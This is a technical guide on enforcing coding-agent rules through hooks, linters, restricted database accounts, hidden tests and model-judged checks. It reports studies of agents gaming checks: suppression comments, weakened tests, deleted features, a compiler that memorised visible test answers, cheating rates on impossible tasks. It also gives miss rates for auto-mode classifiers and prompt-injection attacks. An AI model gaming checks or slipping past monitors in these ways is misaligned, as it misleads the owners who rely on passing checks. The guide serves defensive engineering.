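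At first, a new check should record violations without refusing anything. The npm hook can do this by logging the command and exiting with code 0. If the agent doesn't see the warnings, the log also shows how often it breaks the rule without feedback from the check. For this rule, a hundred legitimate commands without a false alarm are enough to start refusing violations, because a wrong refusal takes only a minute to override.

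The rule on production data should skip this stage, and the restricted database account can take effect immediately. If it blocks something the agent legitimately needs, the owner can grant that permission later.

**Block.** Once the false alarms are gone, the owner can switch the check from logging violations to blocking them, then introduce a violation on purpose to confirm that it works. Rules that need frequent exceptions can stay as warnings.

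**Delete or shorten the sentence.** Some text is usually worth keeping even when a check enforces the rule. Without it, the agent might try npm in every session and learn about pnpm only from the refusal. A few words are enough, preferably ones that tell the agent what to do:

| Original rule | Where the check runs | What stays in the instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm, never npm | Hook and deny rule | "Use pnpm." |
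| Interface code must not import database code | Linter after each edit and in CI | "Pages get their data from src/services." |
| Never delete production data without approval | Database account | "Ask the owner to delete production data." |
| Never write customer data to logs | Type checker and tests | "Log only event names and order numbers." |
| Do not add abstractions the task does not need | None | The whole sentence |

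The owner can usually delete a formatting rule once a formatter runs automatically. Other instructions should stay in the file until their checks run everywhere the team works. If the owner deletes the pnpm rule and a new colleague opens the project in Codex without approving the project's hooks, Codex will have neither the instruction nor the check.

The instruction's original wording belongs in a comment beside the check. If the hook later refuses "npm view", a developer can see that the rule was about installing packages and correct the hook instead of working around it.

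## When a check passes but its purpose is missed

A check measures something code can compute, which is rarely everything its author cares about. The shop's owner wants to be able to change the database without breaking every page, while the linter looks for import lines that mention a certain folder. That measurement is a proxy, or stand-in, for the rule's purpose. The two mostly agree in ordinary work, but an agent that has to make the check pass only needs to change what the check measures, and it can sometimes do that in a way that defeats the purpose.

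### Passing without fixing

Most linters let a developer silence a warning by putting a comment, called a suppression, next to the line. If the agent puts one above the forbidden import on the gift-card page, ESLint reports nothing, and the page still queries the database directly.

An agent can loosen a type in much the same way. If the type checker rejects an email address passed to the shop's logging function, the agent can fix the error by changing the function to accept any text, but then nothing keeps customer data out of the logs.

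An agent can also weaken a test. Suppose a test expects a €50 gift card to have €20 left after a €30 order, but the code leaves €50. The agent can make the test pass by changing the expected amount to €50 or by requiring only that the balance be a number.

Each of these edits is sometimes correct, because warnings can be false alarms, types can be too narrow and tests can be out of date. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a suppression from real Python code that silences a warning about a redefined function. A hook that refused them all would therefore block legitimate work.

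A limit on function length can miss its purpose even if nobody tampers with the check. Suppose the shop limits functions to 40 lines because long ones are hard to follow. One function processes an order from basket to receipt in 60 lines: an opening line, 58 lines of steps in sequence, and a closing line. The quickest fix is to move the last 24 lines of steps into a second function and pass it the values they need, say seven. The first function then has 37 lines, including the call to the second, which has 26. Both pass the check, but anyone who wants to understand how an order is processed now has to read 63 lines in two places and keep track of seven values passed between them.

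A better split would move out the 20 lines that calculate how much of the price a gift card covers, because they use only two values and produce one. That leaves 41 lines in the original function, so this version fails the check, although the worse split passes.

### Why retries turn up shortcuts

An agent can pass a check and miss its purpose without intending to cheat. A hook that sends the agent back until a check passes will stop at the first version that passes, whether or not it is a real fix. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being a real fix and a 5% chance of being a shortcut that passes the check, and otherwise fails. With enough attempts the check will pass, and a third of the time (5/15) it will pass because of a shortcut. If the agent can't find a real fix, every pass will be due to a shortcut.

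Reinforcement learning may make shortcuts more likely, because it rewards a model for results, and passing tests is an easy result to reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Removing the feature along with the defect

In Wynter's experiment with planted defects, agents often removed a defect by deleting the new feature that contained it. Working alone, Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Haiku 4.5 in 13. Scoring only whether the defect was gone would have given Fable 80% instead of 45%.

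Telling the agents exactly where the defects were didn't reliably stop the deletions. Fable's deletions fell to 17, but Sonnet's hardly changed at 29 and Haiku's rose to 19. When the checker also reported the removal of files that the pull request had added, deletions fell to 0 for Fable, 2 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku. The extra check raised the cost of a change by 13% to 42%, partly because more runs needed a second session.

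That check is also a proxy. Across all versions of the experiment, 21 Python repairs kept the file but removed the behavior that the pull request had added. The agent had deleted a validator, which is code that rejects bad input, because it relied on a forbidden import. Both checks passed because the forbidden import was gone and the file still existed.

### Fewer alerts without better security

Security scanners have a similar gap. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write short Python programs with feedback from a scanner. In one method, the harness ran the scanner Semgrep after each new line. If Semgrep flagged a line, the harness removed that line and everything after it, added the finding to the prompt and let the model continue.

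On 73 tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag their solutions, the group compared scanner-guided methods with the same models working unguided. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that was both working and secure rose significantly in only two. For Qwen2.5-72B, the line-by-line method raised the share of working programs without alerts from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share that was both working and secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

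Another language model decided which programs were secure, and its verdicts are debatable. Two human experts who labeled a sample of 50 agreed on only 66%. Random errors in the verdicts make real improvements harder to detect, so the figure of two out of twelve may be too low. Even so, counting alerts would have greatly overstated the benefit.

The models also followed the scanner when its warnings were wrong. In another set of tasks, each program had to run a server that the tests could reach from outside, and Semgrep warns about the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. With one model, the rate of successful attacks on the finished programs fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, mainly because many of the servers could no longer be reached.

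### Tests the agent can see and tests it can't

Tests are usually a better proxy than a line count because they run the code, but they can still mislead. Zhao and colleagues built 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the first set, which tests features one at a time, but never sees the second, which tests them in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The benchmark's score is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

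Agents nearly always came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, depending on how the harness organized its attempts. Large gaps were more common on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't predict the gap for a particular project well.

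In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. One attempt produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another stored the answers to the visible tests and looked them up, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The program managing the attempts selected the second attempt because it had the higher visible score.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, so each one passed its own tests but they failed in combination. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad to me as a label for such failures. → 

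Tests that combine features are harder, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on them. The group's extra case shows this. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests, and its gap was 14.5 points. Nearly all of that gap came from accepting invalid programs, which the original tests didn't cover. Either way, passing tests lead a developer to overestimate how much of the program works.

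Adding visible tests had mixed results. Tests that combined features cut the database task's gap from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, extra tests widened the gap by 25 points.

Asking agents to check their own work for gaming isn't reliable either. In earlier work by the same group, a model reviewed its own history for signs of gaming whenever its visible score improved. The share of runs that raised the visible score without real gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU code, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

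### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated shortcuts from honest failure by giving coding agents tasks that they could not pass honestly. One version of each task changed a test to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 3 where the description implies 2. The other version kept the original test and added a second one that required a different answer. The agents could edit the tests, but they were instructed not to, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

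On 349 tasks from real Python projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when a test had been changed and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On 103 single-function problems with a changed test, it passed only 2.9%. When tests in the real projects contradicted each other, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that handled the tested case differently from other inputs.

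Several changes to the setup affected these rates. All the figures below are for contradictory pairs:

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, single functions | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, real projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, real projects | 55% | 50% |
| Several attempts with feedback | Average of all models, real projects | 33% | 38% |
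| A way to stop and call a human | GPT-5, real projects | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and call a human | o3, real projects | 49% | 12% |

Stricter wording nearly solved the problem for GPT-5 on single functions but helped much less in real projects, which are closer to the shop's work.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. Tests in real projects seldom contradict the task, so GPT-5 wouldn't cheat on 76% of ordinary work. The rates estimate how often an agent cheats when it can't satisfy a check honestly, which can happen when the check is faulty.

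### How often this happens in real projects

Much less evidence comes from everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Milanese and colleagues, who compared 6,582 agent-assisted pull requests with 3,122 that showed no trace of an agent. When code and tests changed together, the agent-assisted pull requests more often added tests (the odds were 1.79 times as high), while the others more often modified or deleted existing tests.

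That doesn't suggest that agents routinely delete tests to get their work accepted. But these counts don't show whether a modified test became stricter, became weaker or was simply brought up to date.

We found no published count of suppression comments in agent-written changes. Harding, of the code-analytics company GitClear, told LeadDev that AI tends to write code that won't be labeled a defect, which leads to code that silently catches errors. GitClear sells tools for measuring code, so this claim is a reason to look for the pattern rather than good evidence of how common it is. A team can search its own commit history for new suppressions in an afternoon.

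### Remedies and their limits

**Hidden tests.** An agent can't tailor its code to tests it can't see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero. Some of that drop was inevitable, because an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test without reading it. The agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Read-only tests avoided that loss and worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but they didn't stop agents from writing code that handles the tested case specially.

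The shop can combine the two by giving the agent ordinary tests and having CI run a few more from a repository that the agent can't read. The extra tests help only while they stay hidden, and they become effectively visible if CI reports every failure in detail and the agent gets ten more attempts.

**Protected configuration.** If the owner has to approve changes to the linter's configuration, an agent can't raise the line limit on its own, but it can still take the other shortcuts. Wynter made the project's rule files read-only, but agents still deleted features. An agent can also get around this protection with suppression comments, because they go in the source files it has to edit.

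**Review of new suppressions.** Some tools hide suppressed findings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Semgrep wrapper from Cisco whose reports show neither the suppression nor a count of suppressed findings. Semgrep and ESLint each have an option to ignore suppression comments. CI can run the linter with and without that option, compare the results, and send any new suppression to the owner with the agent's reason for it. Edits to existing tests and to the logging function's types need the same review, although no comment marks them.

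Review works only if there is little to review, and reviewers can also accept a convincing reason that is wrong. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, models that reviewed agents' transcripts caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating in real projects. They missed some cases where the agent had said its change preserved backward compatibility.

In the standard version of the impossible tasks, the instructions told agents to stop at a faulty test, but the loop made them continue for a fixed number of turns and gave them feedback after every failure. The large drops for GPT-5 and o3 came from letting them report that a rule couldn't be met, using a set phrase that ended the run and asked for a human.

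A hook that sends the agent back until every test passes creates the same problem. The shop's hook could instead let the agent finish if it names the failing check and explains why it can't satisfy it, while CI still blocks the merge. For the 60-line function, the agent could propose the 41-line version and let the owner decide whether to grant an exception.

This exit had much less effect on Opus 4.1. It also requires someone to read the reports, and an agent might use it to avoid difficult work, although Zhong and colleagues found only a relatively small drop in performance on the original tasks.

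### Written rules have the same gap

Agents also follow written rules literally while missing their purpose. Fable made its 44 deletions in response to a plain instruction to fix any problems, with no checker involved. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex followed a line in the rules file and reported success while most of the hidden tests failed. Huang and colleagues measured how often agents did what a rule said, not how often the result served the rule's purpose.

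"Keep functions easy to follow" and a 40-line limit both express the same purpose imperfectly, so it is unfair to compare a check's literal effect with what a written instruction was meant to achieve. Unlike the instruction, which leaves room for judgment, the limit applies even where it gives the wrong answer.

A check that repeatedly sends the agent back probably produces more shortcuts than a written instruction the agent reads once. But a developer who discovers a shortcut can often extend the check to catch it. For deleted validators, Wynter suggests extending the deletion check to cover functions as well as files.

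For function length, the shop can combine a check with a written instruction. The linter can warn at 40 lines without blocking, with a message such as "Split this only if each part makes sense on its own. Otherwise leave it and explain why." The agent may still make a bad split, but it no longer has to make one to finish the task.

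## Rules that need judgement

The 40-line warning needs the sentence beside it because the agent can't tell from the number alone when a long function is fine. Two of the shop's rules, on customer data in logs and on needless abstractions, consist mostly of such guidance. Code can check only part of each rule, so turning either into a check would lose the rest.

### What a sentence can carry

When a written rule becomes an enforced check, the reason for the rule is usually the first thing lost. Suppose an instruction file reads "Never write customer data to logs, because many people can read them." If the company starts using an error-tracking service, the agent can work out that the same concern applies there. A linter rule written for the logging function won't cover the new service until someone extends it.

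A written instruction also leaves room for exceptions nobody listed, while a check allows only the exceptions someone has written into it. For example, if the owner asks for gift cards and mentions that vouchers will follow next week, it's sensible to write one function for both, even though today's task doesn't need it.

Priorities are also hard to put into checks. When an order fails, logging the whole order may be the quickest way to find the bug, but the instruction file can state that protecting customers comes before easier debugging. Separate checks each block what they were built to block, even when two of them conflict.

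A rule such as "Do not add abstractions the task does not need" includes no reason or example, so the agent has to supply its own, which may differ from what the owner had in mind.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers face the same choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal commands by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers fix the number before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

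Rules typically take more effort to create, since someone has to work out the answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it means for something they are about to do.

A rule fixed in advance suits frequent, similar cases, and a standard suits rare, varied ones, because a check takes time to write and saves time only when it is used often. Let *C* be the time needed to write a check, *s* the time to judge one case by hand and *r* the time to run the check on one case. The check saves time once the number of cases exceeds *C*/(*s* − *r*). If a check takes three hours to write and almost no time to run, and judging a change by hand takes two minutes, the owner breaks even after 90 cases. If those cases come in ten kinds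 that each need their own three-hour check, the owner needs 900 cases to break even.

Kaplow points out that when a requirement is decided is separate from how detailed it is. "No function with only one caller" is a rule, and it would still be one with twenty exceptions. Without exceptions, it forbids many harmless functions and allows a needless framework with two callers. Each exception makes the rule more accurate but also harder to write and maintain.

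The shop's logging rule has two parts. The card-number field looks the same in every order, so the owner can write one rule for it. Customers' notes all differ, and deciding whether one identifies somebody takes judgment. Needless abstractions rarely take the same form twice, so the fifth rule is better left as a standard that the owner applies when reviewing a change.

The legal comparison is imperfect because drivers slow down partly because a court might fine them later, whereas a coding agent faces no fine. Its next session also starts with no memory of the last review unless someone records the verdict. Review therefore has to happen after the agent writes the code but before the merge, while the work is still easy to change. If the owner rejects the same kind of wrapper three times, such cases are frequent and similar enough that a specific rule against them may be worth writing.

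### Asking a model to judge

Claude Code can run a model-judged check through a prompt hook. When the agent tries to stop, the hook works like this:

1. The harness sends the hook's input and the developer's prompt to a Claude model, by default the one it uses for background work.
2. The model replies in JSON with "ok" set to true or false, and a reason if it is false.
3. If the reply is true, the agent may stop. If it is false, the agent receives the reason as its next instruction.

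The model can also mark the condition as impossible, and the agent may then stop anyway. The default time limit is 30 seconds.

The effect of the same "false" depends on the event. Before a tool call, it blocks the call and ends the agent's turn, unless the developer sets the continueOnBlock option. According to Anthropic, it does nothing on permission requests, so a check attached to that event always runs but can't block anything.

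A prompt hook doesn't open any files. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this limits which conditions work with "/goal", a command built on such a hook that keeps Claude working until a condition holds. "All tests in test/auth pass" works because Claude runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation, whereas Claude can satisfy "Finish the project" just by claiming to be finished. A prompt hook that asks about needless abstractions may likewise judge the agent's description of its code instead of the code itself.

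An agent hook can look at the code itself. It starts a second agent, which can read and search files for up to 50 turns before giving its verdict:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [
      {
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "agent",
            "prompt": "Compare the user's request with the code written for it. Object only if the code adds a class, layer or option that the request clearly does not need. Name it and describe the direct version. $ARGUMENTS",
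            "timeout": 120
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production work.

Because the trigger is guaranteed, the judge model considers the question every time, separately from the rest of a long session, but its answer can still be wrong. The judge may also share the working agent's blind spots, since models from different companies largely failed the same rules in *Harness-IF*.

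Even a fairly good judge can raise more false objections than real ones. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a needless abstraction, and the judge finds 8 of them but also objects to a tenth of the other 90. Of its 17 objections, 9 are wrong. If the agent has to rework the code after every objection, more than half of the rework replaces code that was fine. For the fifth rule, the owner could run the same prompt in CI and post the verdict as a comment, because someone has to read the change anyway.

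### How accurate the judges are

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared a model with simpler methods on a task close to judging tool calls. Three people labeled 120 tools by what each can do, such as delete, send or spend. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with them on the main action for 90.0% of the tools, compared with 78.3% for keyword matching. It agreed on the complete set of labels for 72.5% of the tools, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching.

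Yan then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The model missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it labeled the same tools ten times, its labels for ten clear cases never changed, but its action labels for five of ten difficult cases did. The set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these aren't error rates for ordinary work. The results suggest that a model is least consistent on borderline cases, which are the main reason to use a model.

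There is less evidence on how well models judge code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look right but are wrong. It also included correct patches, but only 35, so its false-alarm rates are imprecise. Repeated runs showed only that Opus changes its verdict less than about 16% of the time, and the smaller models weren't tested this way. In the ContextCov experiment, comments from a model reviewer didn't help the agent solve more tasks. No model in these tests was asked to judge whether code contained needless abstractions.

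### Claude Code's auto mode

Much more data exists on auto mode, in which a model takes over most permission decisions. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it treats an action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder.
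2. Most other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model looks again and reasons before it decides.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get past the check. It also removes tool output, because planted instructions arrive there.

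Because of the first step, auto mode can't enforce the shop's rules against bad log lines and needless abstractions. Both are introduced by edits inside the project folder, and auto mode never checks those edits.

For the actions it does judge, the miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Dangerous actions | Published | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted | First post | 17% |
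| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | First post | 5.7% |
| 1,053 trials with a clearly dangerous command | August 2026 | 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | August 2026 | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant figure for a shop whose agent isn't malicious, but it comes from so few cases that the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize a force push. The shop's third rule also depends on whether the user has given consent, so auto mode can't replace the limits on the database account.

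In the first post, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, or about one in a session of 300 calls. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second look can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses, which rose from 6.6% to 17% on the real cases. A false block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

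Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests of its own product. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate as high as 81% and found that 36.8% of actions fell outside what the classifier examines. The spread from 5.7% to 81% mostly reflects differences in the test cases, so it doesn't give a team a single rate to plan around.

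### What people let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the earlier post. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more revealing test with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

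The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an owner guarding real orders might do much better. It is harder to dismiss the drop in their refusal rate over a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Many users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

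Developers who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully read all or most of the agent's code, 61% regularly let some kind of action through without examining it closely. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but they give little reason to think that warning developers about incidents in the team chat would make them more careful.

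*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Many prompts also give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Like a hook, the shop's owner would have trouble judging "node scripts/cleanup.js" from the command alone.

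Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The session took about eleven minutes. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. Some were mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance, and people may have wanted them.

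A third group wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of the plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though this may be partly because plans are wrong more often than single commands. However, a plan to "remove old test orders" doesn't show which rows the agent will delete.

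The shop needs approval for production data only a few times a year, so the owner has time to read each request properly. The request should state which database and how many orders the command would affect, and whether a backup exists, because the owner would have to guess these from the command alone.

### Writing the sentence better

When a rule stays in text, a direct instruction is a good start, since agents followed conditional wording less often. The shop's fifth rule could become:

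> Write the most direct code that fulfills the request. The next reader has to follow every layer you add. To support one discount code, write a function that lowers the price, not a promotions framework.

The second sentence gives a reason. Adding a reason made no difference for Opus 5 in the wording experiment, but the reason there didn't change what counted as compliance. A reason is more likely to help when the agent meets a case that the rule doesn't mention. Tsuchida and colleagues didn't test such cases, nor did they test adding examples to a rule. An example can backfire if the agent takes it for the whole rule and avoids frameworks only for discounts.

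Text can also load close to the work it concerns. Claude Code supports rule files with a list of paths, and Anthropic says that such a file enters the context only when Claude touches a matching file. The shop could keep its logging rule in one:

```markdown
---
paths:
  - "src/**/*.js"
---
Log only event names and order numbers, because many people can read the logs.
Text that a customer typed can contain a name or an address, so keep it out.
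```

This keeps the rule out of sessions that only touch documentation. Anthropic gives no figures on whether agents follow such rules more often.

Some guidance works best in the request itself. No check can determine from the code whether the shop needs an abstraction for promotions, but the owner may know. The owner can then tell the agent, "Add one discount code. We don't plan any other promotions."

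### Checking part of a rule

A rule can be part code and part text. For the logging rule, the shop can check the part that repeats in code and describe the rest in the written instructions.

The owner lists the fields that always hold customer data, such as "email", "phone" and "cardNumber", and a linter rejects any log call that uses one of them. The logging function then scans the finished message, because a value can arrive under another name. It can recognize email addresses by their form. Payment card numbers contain a checksum, so the scanner can ignore most other long numbers, though about one in ten random numbers still passes. Sixteen-digit order numbers would cause such false matches, and shorter ones would avoid them. The scanner should mask what it finds instead of raising an error, because an error during logging could interrupt a customer's order.

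None of this detects the note "Please leave it with Mrs. Keller at number 12". The strict type for log messages would keep it out of the logs, but only where the code uses that type. The written rule and the owner's review of new log lines cover the remaining cases.

A partial check can create false confidence. If a scanner that checks only for listed fields reports "no customer data", the agent and the owner may both stop looking. The message "no listed fields found" is accurate and doesn't rule out other customer data.

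For the fifth rule, code can help the owner decide which changes to read first. A script could flag any small request that adds more than three files or a new dependency. The owner would still have to judge whether an abstraction is needed, because the count is a poor measure of that.

### Whether stronger models favor prose

The case for relying more on written instructions is that stronger models need less help following them. Changing the wording moved Sonnet 5's compliance by 54 points, but Opus 5's by only 14. Resistance to planted instructions has also improved, at least in one test. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Even without auto mode or permission prompts, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. This result weakens one of the main arguments for enforcing rules in code.

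A team shouldn't rely on that improvement, though. In the same test, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with full access, so switching agents could undo it. The attacks had been tuned against the older Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against a current model might succeed more often. Opus 5 also still missed the one-line instruction in a good share of sessions.

In Kaplow's terms, better models make standards easier to apply because they interpret them better, and rules easier to create because they can write the checks. Neither effect changes the restrictions on the database account. For an import boundary, the help with writing checks probably matters more, since an agent can draft the linter rule in minutes and it then runs for years. Nobody knows of a good check for needless abstractions, so any improvement there has to come from the agent or the reviewer.

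### Where the five rules end up

| Rule | What code enforces | What a model or person decides | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm, never npm | A hook, with a deny rule as backup | Very little; the file keeps "Use pnpm." | npm started inside a script, and machines where neither control is active |
| No database imports in interface code | A linter after each edit and in CI | The owner approves exceptions and changes to the linter | Modules loaded at runtime, and indirect imports unless the shop adds an import-graph tool |
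| No deleting production data without approval | A database account without the right to delete or change rows | The owner carries out approved deletions by hand | A stronger credential that the agent finds, and the owner's own mistakes; separate backups limit the damage |
| No customer data in logs | Strict types, a list of known fields, a scanner and tests | The agent follows the written rule for free text, and the owner reads new log lines | Names and addresses in free text that get past both |
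| No unneeded abstractions | Nothing blocks; a script flags unusually large changes | The agent follows the written rule, a model may comment, and the owner decides before the merge | Small additions that each look reasonable and pile up over time |
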